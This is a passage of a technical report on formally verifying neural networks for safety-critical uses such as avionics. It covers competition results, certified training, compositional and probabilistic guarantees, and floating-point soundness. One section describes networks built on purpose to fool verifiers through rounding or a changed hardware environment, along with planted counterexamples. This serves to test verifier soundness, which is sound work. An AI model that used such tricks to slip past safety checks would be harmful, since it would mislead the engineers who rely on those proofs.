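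To judge whether a network can feasibly be verified, an engineer therefore needs to know how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and what operations the network uses. The most direct check is to run the bounding step once and count the unstable units.

### What the 94% covers

The winner solved 94% of the instances in the main track, but this figure depends heavily on which instances people chose.

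Nearly a third of them come from the sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have 4,000 parameters. Without it, the figure is 91%. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 190 come from five benchmarks, all testing the robustness of image classifiers. It solved 77% of the instances in those five benchmarks and over 99% in the other 19.

The image benchmarks also leave out many easy instances. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that simple bounds could verify, so 123 out of 200 does not estimate how many ordinary images the tool could handle. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN alone could verify, but keeps some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that give false proofs. Another benchmark deliberately includes 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds.

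The proposers of the transformer benchmark filtered out most instances with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, as they warn. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other tool, but this is weak evidence that tools can prove the remaining 77 properties.

Other choices raise the figure. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and teams are less likely to vote for one their tool can't read. Many benchmarks also return from earlier years, which gives teams time to tune their tools to them. An instance also counts as solved when the tool finds that the property is violated, as it did in 1,182 of the winner's 3,164 solved instances, so the 94% measures how often the tool reached an answer, whether or not the network was safe.

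The time limits are short compared with what a certification project could allow. Many instances had only 100 seconds. But even four weeks, about 24,000 times as long, is enough for only 14 or 15 more doublings of the number of cases.

Comparing the figure with the previous year's wouldn't show how much the tools have improved, because the instances changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed that year on 16 benchmarks in the main track, under the same six-hour cap and points for right and wrong answers. α,β-CROWN won then too. VGG-16 was in the smaller extended track in 2025 but had enough votes for the main track in 2026, which suggests that more teams now expect to handle it. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor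 in 2026, so even comparing its results on the same benchmark would partly measure the hardware.

### A verifier built in two months

Vibecheck, a new verifier in 2026, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines most of the methods in the previous section, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, came 11th.

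α,β-CROWN grew out of a series of research papers going back to 2018, with contributors from several universities. That two people could come within 3% of its score in two months shows how cheap it has become to implement published methods. They were specialists, however, and Bak had written a verifier before. He is also one of the competition's organisers and helped to propose three of its benchmarks, but vibecheck did no better than α,β-CROWN on any of them.

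The underlying problem has not become easier. On the five image benchmarks where α,β-CROWN solved 77% of instances, vibecheck solved 75%. On the fully connected classifiers, each solved 152 of 180. The two programs were written separately, so code quality probably doesn't explain why they reach almost the same limit. The cause could be the methods they share or the difficulty of the instances, and these results don't show which.

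A company can now realistically write its own verifier if its network is too unusual for existing tools to read. It could also build a second tool to check the first, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence if both use the same methods.

### Memory

Verification can also fail because the graphics processor runs out of memory. In branch and bound, the network's weights contribute little to this problem, even though they take up a lot of memory when training or running a large network.

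Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the memory needed to verify a handwritten-digit classifier whose weights take up about 1.5 MB. Verification took about 1.5 GB, a thousand times as much. Nearly all of that memory went to the adjustable slopes in α-CROWN, because the verifier needs a separate slope for each unstable unit in each case it is processing. Peak memory was 212 MB with 512 cases at a time and 1,537 MB with 4,096. Processing fewer cases at once saves memory but makes the search take longer. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB.

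If the verifier only computes bounds and never splits, the weights matter more for memory use. A network with four layers of 4,096 units needed 3.8 GB at peak, and doubling the width raised this to 14.8 GB. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width, and so does the size of the coefficient tables that CROWN carries backwards through the network.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to reduce memory use by splitting the work between two graphics processors. Storing half of the weights on each and assembling a layer only when needed cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on the wide networks without changing the bounds. This saved almost no memory in branch and bound, because the slopes were not divided between the processors. Splitting the calculation as well as the weights halved memory use but gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. They conclude that the next step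 is to divide the slopes, which nobody had done for this kind of verifier when they wrote.

### How far verification has reached into language models

Language models combine several of these difficulties. They are deep, they use attention throughout, and their slopes would need far more memory than those of an image classifier. Their inputs are also sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), so it is less clear what counts as a small change.

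*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier with no access to a model's internals may have to query it on every sequence in the input set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten, which is too many to test. The paper therefore recommends restricting the input set to one with a compact description, such as all strings that match a pattern.

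Another approach is to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. These limits multiply. If each of 12 layers can at most triple a change, the guarantee is only that the whole model amplifies it by no more than 3¹², or about 530,000 times, even if real changes never grow nearly that much. Training the model to keep these factors small also prevents attention from switching sharply from one token to another, which some tasks require.

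In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the small network, over a box that contains several rephrasings of a sentence. This could be practical for a safety filter, but it leaves the language model unverified. The leading tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

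Researchers often study language models by training a second, more readable network to imitate part of a layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verifiers to prove limits on how far the imitation can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. They worked with GPT-2, from 2019, and four newer models with one to two billion parameters.

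For an early layer of GPT-2, the imitation's values provably differ from the original's by no more than about 1. This bound is not very tight, since replacing words in the input could change the original layer's values by about as much. The bounds grew in later layers, and so did the differences that attacks found, so the imitations really were worse there.

These proofs cover one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Ladner and Althoff built a new input set at each layer around the values that rephrased sentences had produced there. A proof for the whole model would have to carry the original set through every layer, and that set might contain values that none of the rephrased sentences produced. The proofs for separate layers therefore don't amount to a proof for the whole model.

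Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, report results for all of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. They check, for instance, whether a given part of the attention mechanism keeps focusing on the same token when the input changes slightly. For the first layer they have a mathematical proof. For deeper layers they approximate the preceding layers by a linear function and have to allow for the error. They have a formula that gives a safe limit on this error, but in practice they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found none, which is encouraging. But because the error is estimated, the results for the whole model are test evidence rather than a proof.

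The perturbations in the study are also very small. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and the larger perturbations move these numbers by 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. None of these perturbations turns one word into another, so the results don't cover replacing even one word with a synonym. When Zhang and colleagues moved to a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41% of cases, although attacks failed on 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

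## Designing a component so that it can be verified

For the toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), with x from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, and proving y ≤ 0.1 takes linear bounds and a split. Another network with two ReLU units computes exactly the same function:

y = −ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(−x))

Interval bounds are enough to verify this network. The inner unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the outer unit's lies between 0 and 0.5, and y is never above 0. A team whose verifier times out can therefore change the network as well as the verifier. It can also make a weaker claim, or make its claim about a different part of the system, but all of these options have drawbacks.

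| Option | Price |
|---|---|
| Train the network to be easy to verify | lower accuracy |
| Use fewer inputs or a smaller network | a narrower function, or more networks to manage |
| Verify the network or system in parts | some true properties become unprovable |
| Accept a probabilistic guarantee | failures remain possible, and nobody knows where |
| Check the network's answers with ordinary code | needs an independent check and a safe fallback |
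| Replace the network with verified code | needs a full specification |

### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. In an image classifier with two classes, the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other's. A common loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which shrinks as the margin grows. Certified training computes this loss from a proven lower bound on the margin over all permitted changes to the image.

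Suppose the margin is 2 on a training image. An attack finds a slightly changed image with a margin of 0.5, and interval bounds show only that the margin can't fall below −1.

| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Verified | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss is between 0.47 and 1.31. If training brings the verified loss below 0.69 (ln 2), the lower bound on the margin is above zero, and the network provably classifies every permitted variant of that image correctly.

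Training on the verified loss alone lowers accuracy a lot, so most methods mix it with another loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare several of these methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The oldest, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the verified one while the permitted change grows. MTL-IBP adds α times the verified loss to (1 − α) times the adversarial loss, which gives 0.56 in the example if α is 0.1. SABR computes intervals only over a small box around the point that the attack found. Because that box doesn't cover every permitted change, a verifier has to supply the proof after training.

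Methods based on intervals currently give the best results, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in use. One likely reason is that training can find weights for which intervals are tight, as they are for the second version of the toy network.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN tried to verify 10,000 robustness properties of each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. The radius is the largest permitted change to each colour value, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved the network stays correct within that radius.

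| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

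The figures at 2/255 don't establish that the wide network is less robust. Subtracting certified images and timeouts from the correctly classified ones leaves about 11% of images for either network, and a small change can break these. The wide network has more timeouts, so its robustness is less certain. The truly robust share lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, but an assessor can only credit what the team has proved, and the team could not prove this within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

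At 8/255, there were few timeouts, and width did not affect how many. But these networks classify only 57% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary training gets above 95% on CIFAR-10. Such low accuracy would rule them out for almost any safety function. Kaulen and colleagues also find that progress at this radius has stalled, and that plain IBP is still among the best methods when standard accuracy has priority.

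Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer. A team can avoid some of this by setting a shorter time limit while it is choosing a design and saving the long runs for the final network. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and got the same set of best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

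Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images instead gave worse trade-offs in every case. An assessor who receives a certified accuracy should ask which images the team used for tuning.

### Fewer inputs and smaller networks

A team can remove inputs by using several networks instead of one, as in HCAS, an open-source research system that advises pilots to turn left or right to avoid a collision. Its advisory depends on the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that HCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of the time to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network then has only three inputs. For a single layer of 300 units,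 going from five inputs to three lowers the maximum number of linear regions from about 20 billion to 4.5 million.

The team then has 40 networks to train and trace, and needs a rule for times that fall between the eight chosen values. HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two more inputs but excludes most real encounters.

Making a network smaller may not reduce its accuracy. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 units on HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS. Typical accuracy stopped improving at 50 to 100 units per layer, and three to five layers worked best. These functions have three or four inputs, so the result is weak evidence about networks that process images.

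Small networks can also be verified for stronger properties, such as global robustness, which requires the verifier to compare two runs with neither input fixed. The best earlier tool could handle 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues propagate bounds on the difference between the two runs, and can handle networks 500 ReLUs wide, or six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs.

They had to weaken the property as well. An existing definition requires that a small change to the input never change a confident answer, and their experiments suggest that even sensible networks can fail it. Their own definition only forbids two nearby inputs from getting confident but different answers. A small change may still turn a confident "clear" into an unsure "obstacle", so the rest of the system must handle unsure answers safely.

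### Proving the parts separately

A verifier that runs out of memory on a deep network may be able to verify half of it. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) splits a network into consecutive parts. The verifier proves bounds on the outputs of one part, which become the input set for the next.

The worked example splits a network into two parts, with two values passing from the first to the second. The verifier first bounds these values by ±5 and ±10, which is too loose to prove the property for the second part. The tool then samples inputs, finds values within ±2 and ±4, and tries bounds in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove these, but its attempt establishes bounds of ±4 and ±7. Within those bounds the second part satisfies the property, so the whole network does too.

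This tool, CoVeNN, proved 95 of 140 robustness properties of networks with up to 110 layers when it used NeuralSAT to verify the parts, and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues attribute much of that difference to α,β-CROWN's poor support for one type of layer. Used alone, NeuralSAT proved 14 of the properties and α,β-CROWN proved 11. They often failed because they ran out of the 24 GB of graphics memory.

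The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) shows how cutting a network can lose information needed for a proof. If we cut it after the ReLUs, the limits at the cut are the interval bounds on each unit. These bounds are exact, so no refinement can tighten them, but they ignore the relationship between the units and therefore cannot prove that y ≤ 0.1. Similarly, CoVeNN never reports a violation, because a value at the cut that violates the property may be one that no input produces.

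Engineers can also divide the system into the network and everything around it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes proving that one component meets the requirement under an assumption, and that another component guarantees the assumption. In a very rough model of the toy steering example, each time step moves the aircraft sideways by 0.1 metres per degree of steering. A verifier can prove that for d from 0 to 3 the network's steering angle lies between −4 and 0 degrees, with the signs reversed on the left. An aircraft between 0 and 3 metres right of the line will therefore be between 0.4 metres left and 3 metres right after the next step. It follows that an aircraft that starts within 3 metres of the line always stays within 3 metres, even though the verifier examined only single steps.

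*Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) carries out this kind of argument in theorem provers, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. It proves, for example, that a medical device with a neural controller is safe over unlimited time. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of the same type, with nine control tasks that have two to six state variables. The verifier has to show, for the whole bounded state space, that a system inside its safe set never leaves it. This kind of argument requires someone to find a suitable safe set and write down how the machine moves.

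### Accepting a probability instead of a proof

Conformal inference gives a guarantee from samples and works for any network that can be run. The engineer chooses a distribution over the input set, draws m inputs from it, and computes a score R for each, such as how far the output moves from its original value. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the ℓ-th smallest, R_ℓ, as the limit. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee in two levels:

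Pr[ Pr[R_new ≤ R_ℓ] > 1 − ε ] > 1 − B

The inner probability, called coverage, is over a new input from the same distribution, and the outer one, called confidence, is over the random draw of the original sample. B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, evaluated at 1 − ε.

If the engineer takes the largest score as the limit, B is (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.001 and 6,905 samples, B is just under 0.001, so the engineer can say with 99.9% confidence that a new input's score has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit. Using the second-largest score instead gives a lower limit, but the same guarantee requires about 9,200 samples.

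This guarantee can hold even when the property is false. The toy steering network exceeds a limit of 3.99 degrees on one six-hundredth of its range, so it still satisfies "at least 99% of positions are within the limit". The method also doesn't show where the failures are. The guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution. If the engineer samples pixel noise uniformly, the result doesn't cover fog or an attacker who searches for bad inputs. Even if the inputs in service matched the samples, a 0.1% chance of failure per image, at ten images a second, could mean a failure about every 100 seconds.

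Conformal inference is most useful where proof is infeasible. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. If each pixel has a separate guarantee, the failure bounds add up, so 1,000 pixels with a 0.1% chance of failure each give a combined bound of 100%. A joint guarantee avoids this, but it is very loose if it uses a simple box around all the outputs. Their method clips each output to a convex region built from earlier samples, and uses conformal inference only to bound how far the real output can differ from the clipped one. The traceability matrix entry for the result should state the sampling distribution, ε and the confidence.

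### Checking the answers in ordinary code

For collision avoidance, a complete specification exists. Engineers compute the best advice for each situation by optimisation and store it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table but makes mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues build what they call a safety net. They run the trained network on every point of the table's grid and, wherever the network is wrong, store the right answer in a smaller table. In service, ordinary code checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

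| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combination is right at every grid point, and it would be even with a bad network, though the table would be larger. No verifier is needed because the grid is finite and a computer can try every point. However, real encounters fall between grid points, and the system rounds each to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart, so the pilot may get the advice for an encounter whose angles differ from the real ones by a few degrees. The original system interpolates between points instead.

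Christensen and colleagues describe a 2021 design that avoids the rounding. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. They added the boxes without a proof to the table of corrections. These checks cover the space between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a time to closest approach of zero. Neither design is full-sized. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the real horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS.

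Most teams don't have a table of right answers, but they may have a rule for recognising unacceptable ones. One line of code can limit the toy network's steering to ±4 degrees whatever the network computes, but the network could still steer 4 degrees the wrong way. To catch that error, the monitor needs a second source of position to determine which side of the line the aircraft is on. The three-camera runway system compares its cameras for this purpose, although fog could cause the same error in all three.

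A monitor also needs a fallback. A taxiing aircraft can brake when the monitor rejects an answer, but an aircraft about to touch down has fewer options. False alarms trigger the fallback too, so the team needs a requirement that limits how often they occur and evidence that the fallback is safe.

### Taking the network out

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that engineers use powerful networks to discover algorithms instead of deploying the networks themselves. AI would then write those algorithms as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification written by people. Nobody would have to read the code or the proof, because a program of about 300 lines of Python can check the proof.

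Extraction is trivial for the toy steering network because each of its three straight pieces becomes one line of code. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, a larger share of what they have learned can be extracted this way.

The success rates he reports are for the later step, from specification to proved code. AI systems proved existing code correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When they also had to write the code, they succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI has become much better at proofs since then, so these rates are probably out of date. They also don't measure how much of a trained network can be turned into code. A team that cannot specify mathematically what a pedestrian looks like would not be helped by a better prover.

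That gap is central to a wider dispute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues for building AI systems around a model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. A later defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, treats a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques.

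Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the real world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs need fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of them. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, software would struggle to get data about the world accurate enough to apply them.

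In a comment on the essay, Steve Omohundro, who favours provable safety, accepts most of these specific points and agrees that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty. He draws a different conclusion because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are far better at mathematics. He proposes proving properties of "gatekeepers", which stand between a network and the actions it can take, much like the monitors above. He doesn't expect anyone to verify large networks directly.

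Omohundro's reply doesn't answer the main objection, because better mathematics would make proofs easier but wouldn't show that a model of the world is accurate. How much the objection matters depends on the component. The collision-avoidance table comes from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. If real aircraft often do what the model treats as very unlikely, a safety net will give bad advice even when it works as designed. But people who know how aircraft fly can examine that model and compare it with flight records, without having to examine the network. For a component that works from camera images, the model would have to predict pixels. Researchers have used learned models for this, but the proof then depends on another network.

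## Whether a proof holds for the deployed network

In the bearing example, a verifier proved requirement R4, that the estimate is at most 50 hours if the wear readings are in the near-failure range. The entry listed exact arithmetic as an assumption, but the computer that runs the estimator rounds nearly every result. The proof may not hold for the deployed network for other reasons too: the verifier may have a bug, engineers convert the trained file into other code, and someone eventually retrains the network.

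### Rounding

Single-precision floating point, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), it can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a unit adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The true sum is 1. A processor that adds from left to right first gets 16,777,217, rounds it to 16,777,216, and ends with 0. A second processor that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. The property "the sum is at least 0.5" holds in exact arithmetic and on the second processor, but fails on the first.

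Few trained networks contain numbers that large, but rounding can also break a property at ordinary sizes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), an activation function that never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic. In single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. Single-precision numbers are spaced twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, and rounding to this wider spacing makes the denominator grow by a third more than the numerator. A proof that a network with SoftSign units is monotonic could therefore be correct for real numbers but not hold for the deployed network.

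The order of additions is often unknown. The ONNX file format doesn't prescribe one, and according to *TAO* (2025), results in deployed systems also vary with how the software merges and schedules operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. Every verifier missed the bad behaviour in at least two networks. On one graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but almost none when it processed them individually. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't solve this, because its result still applies to the real-number network.

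Somebody has to build such a network on purpose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined whether rounding also breaks proofs by accident, by searching for false proofs in three normally trained image classifiers. The search found them only for changes to the image of about 0.000002 or less, and found none at the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted 24 of its 9,549 robustness proofs. For the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, it refuted 370, or 7.9%. The team therefore needs to control who can edit the weights, even if it has a proof.

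Murray's remedy is an extra term in the check. Let m be the margin by which the chosen class wins, ε the largest permitted change to the input, and L a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input does. The usual check is m > Lε. Murray requires

m > Lε + E

where E is a proved limit on the effect of rounding anywhere in the input set. If m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the proof survives as long as E is below 0.5.

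On handwritten digits, the extra term lowers the share of test images proved both robust and correctly classified only slightly, from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 the share falls from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% if the team also measures rounding against a double-precision run. With 16-bit numbers, the method proves nothing. ERAN is an older tool that accounts for rounding, and its share on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the comparison undercounted its rounding errors. Most verifiers avoid this loss by assuming real arithmetic, and Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV among them.

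Fixing the environment also helps. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed calculation if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Matching these is probably realistic for fixed code on one core of an embedded processor, but much less so for a graphics processor.

### Verifying the code itself

Engineers could also skip the real-number model and verify the network's C code with a general software verifier, which handles floating-point numbers directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

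CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but reported 121 faults that didn't exist. PeSCo reported that ten faulty programs were safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC, which the paper's authors help to develop, solved 162 tasks with no wrong answers. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none wrong. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 tasks taken from the neural network verification competition, and no other tool solved any of them.

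These tools are therefore far from replacing neural network verifiers, but they can be useful for small pieces of code, such as an activation function that a team has written itself. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks on single layers.

Manino and colleagues also replayed the competition's counterexamples on the C versions of the networks. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples still produced a violation.

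### Wrong answers from verifiers

For the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT in fourth place, and 955 for Agate, which came last. These totals include violations reported without a valid counterexample, a much less dangerous fault than a false proof. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples contributed to its poor result, and has since fixed the bug. The published totals don't show how many of each tool's incorrect results were false proofs.

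A low total of rejected proofs is weak evidence that the verifiers are reliable. When tools disagree, the organisers reject a proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes can earn full points. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark because of an error in how it used an external solver.

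Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this kind of error. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept 206 counterexamples that a strong attack couldn't find. A verifier that reports a proof of a property that one of these counterexamples disproves must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which several of the test's designers work on.

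Half of the original examples had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property is false in the version used in the 2025 competition, so an unsound verifier can pass it more easily. The 3-SAT benchmark also has known answers, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't.

Even checking a counterexample involves rounding. Under the 2026 tolerance rule, a borderline counterexample earns points but can't overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. Without any tolerance, a tool could lose points for a genuine counterexample that the reference software rounds to the safe side. Fixing the version of the reference software makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't show what the aircraft's computer would do, so a team should replay any borderline counterexample on its own hardware.

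### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the network y = h₁ − h₂ from the earlier example, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5), a counterexample to the property y ≤ 0.1 would be an input for which h₁ − h₂ > 0.1.

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = x + 0.5. Substituting these gives −0.5 > 0.1, which is false.
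- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. Adding h₂ ≥ 0 to the first inequality gives h₁ > 0.1, so 0 > 0.1, which is also false.

The certificate records the split and, for each case, the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them up. All the multipliers are 1 here. Finding a good split and the multipliers can take hours, but the checker only multiplies and adds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver. It also proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

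The difficulty is the number of cases. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 per property in the experiment described earlier, and every case at the end of a chain of splits needs its own multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need. The best method shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer. Some verifiers also have to switch off optimisations while they record a proof, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. It proposes, in work still in progress, to prove the property for a simplified network and then prove that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

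The competition doesn't require certificates yet, and its organisers describe them as a longer-term goal. A certificate protects only against errors in the solver's search. If the verifier translated a layer into the wrong inequalities, a correct certificate can describe a different network. The example uses exact arithmetic, so its certificate doesn't cover rounding when the deployed network runs.

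### From the trained file to the target computer

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, ask when results obtained on a trained model still hold for the version in the aircraft. Reproducing the trained model bit for bit would guarantee that they do, but it requires copying the order of every operation and its assignment to hardware, which takes a great deal of work. They use an error budget instead. If the largest acceptable error is R and the implementation shifts no output by more than ε, the trained model's error must be at most R − ε.

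They tried this on one network that estimates a helicopter's weight and another that estimates its loads. The strictest accuracy requirement allowed a shift of 0.008 for the weight network and 0.015 for the loads network.

| Number format | Largest shift, weight | Largest shift, loads |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
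| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |

Two shifts published as 0.01 count as failures even though the limit is 0.015, perhaps because the published figures are truncated to one significant digit. Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor, and the others ran on a server.

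The same subtraction works for a proof. If the deployed bearing estimator can differ from the real-number network by at most 0.1 hours, the team should have the verifier prove a limit of 49.9 hours instead of 50. But the 0.1 must hold for every input in the set. Valot and colleagues measured their shifts on 4,288 and 2,000 test inputs and left proving a limit on them to later work. A proof that relies on a measured shift therefore provides only test evidence about the deployed network.

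Converting the file can also introduce mistakes. ONNX leaves some details of its operations undefined, including what happens when a result is too large for the number format. Valot and colleagues had to modify the exported files before the code generators would accept them. No generator supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so they rebuilt that model by hand in Scade, a design tool for avionics software. A proof about the original file would not reveal an error made in rebuilding the model, so the team should verify the last version the verifier can read.

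Quantisation, which replaces the weights with less precise numbers, changes the function the network computes. It helps verification in one way, because integer sums come out the same in any order, provided no total overflows. The accelerator in Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits, so it can add over 130,000 products of the largest possible size without overflow. It then cuts the totals back to 8 bits, and a proof has to include that step.

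The accelerator's original compiler, TVM, transforms a network so many times that the result is hard to trace back to the original. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote a replacement that saves the output of each step, so an assessor can compare the data before and after it. So far they have run a small image classifier, LeNet-5, on simulators of the accelerator.

### What lapses when something changes

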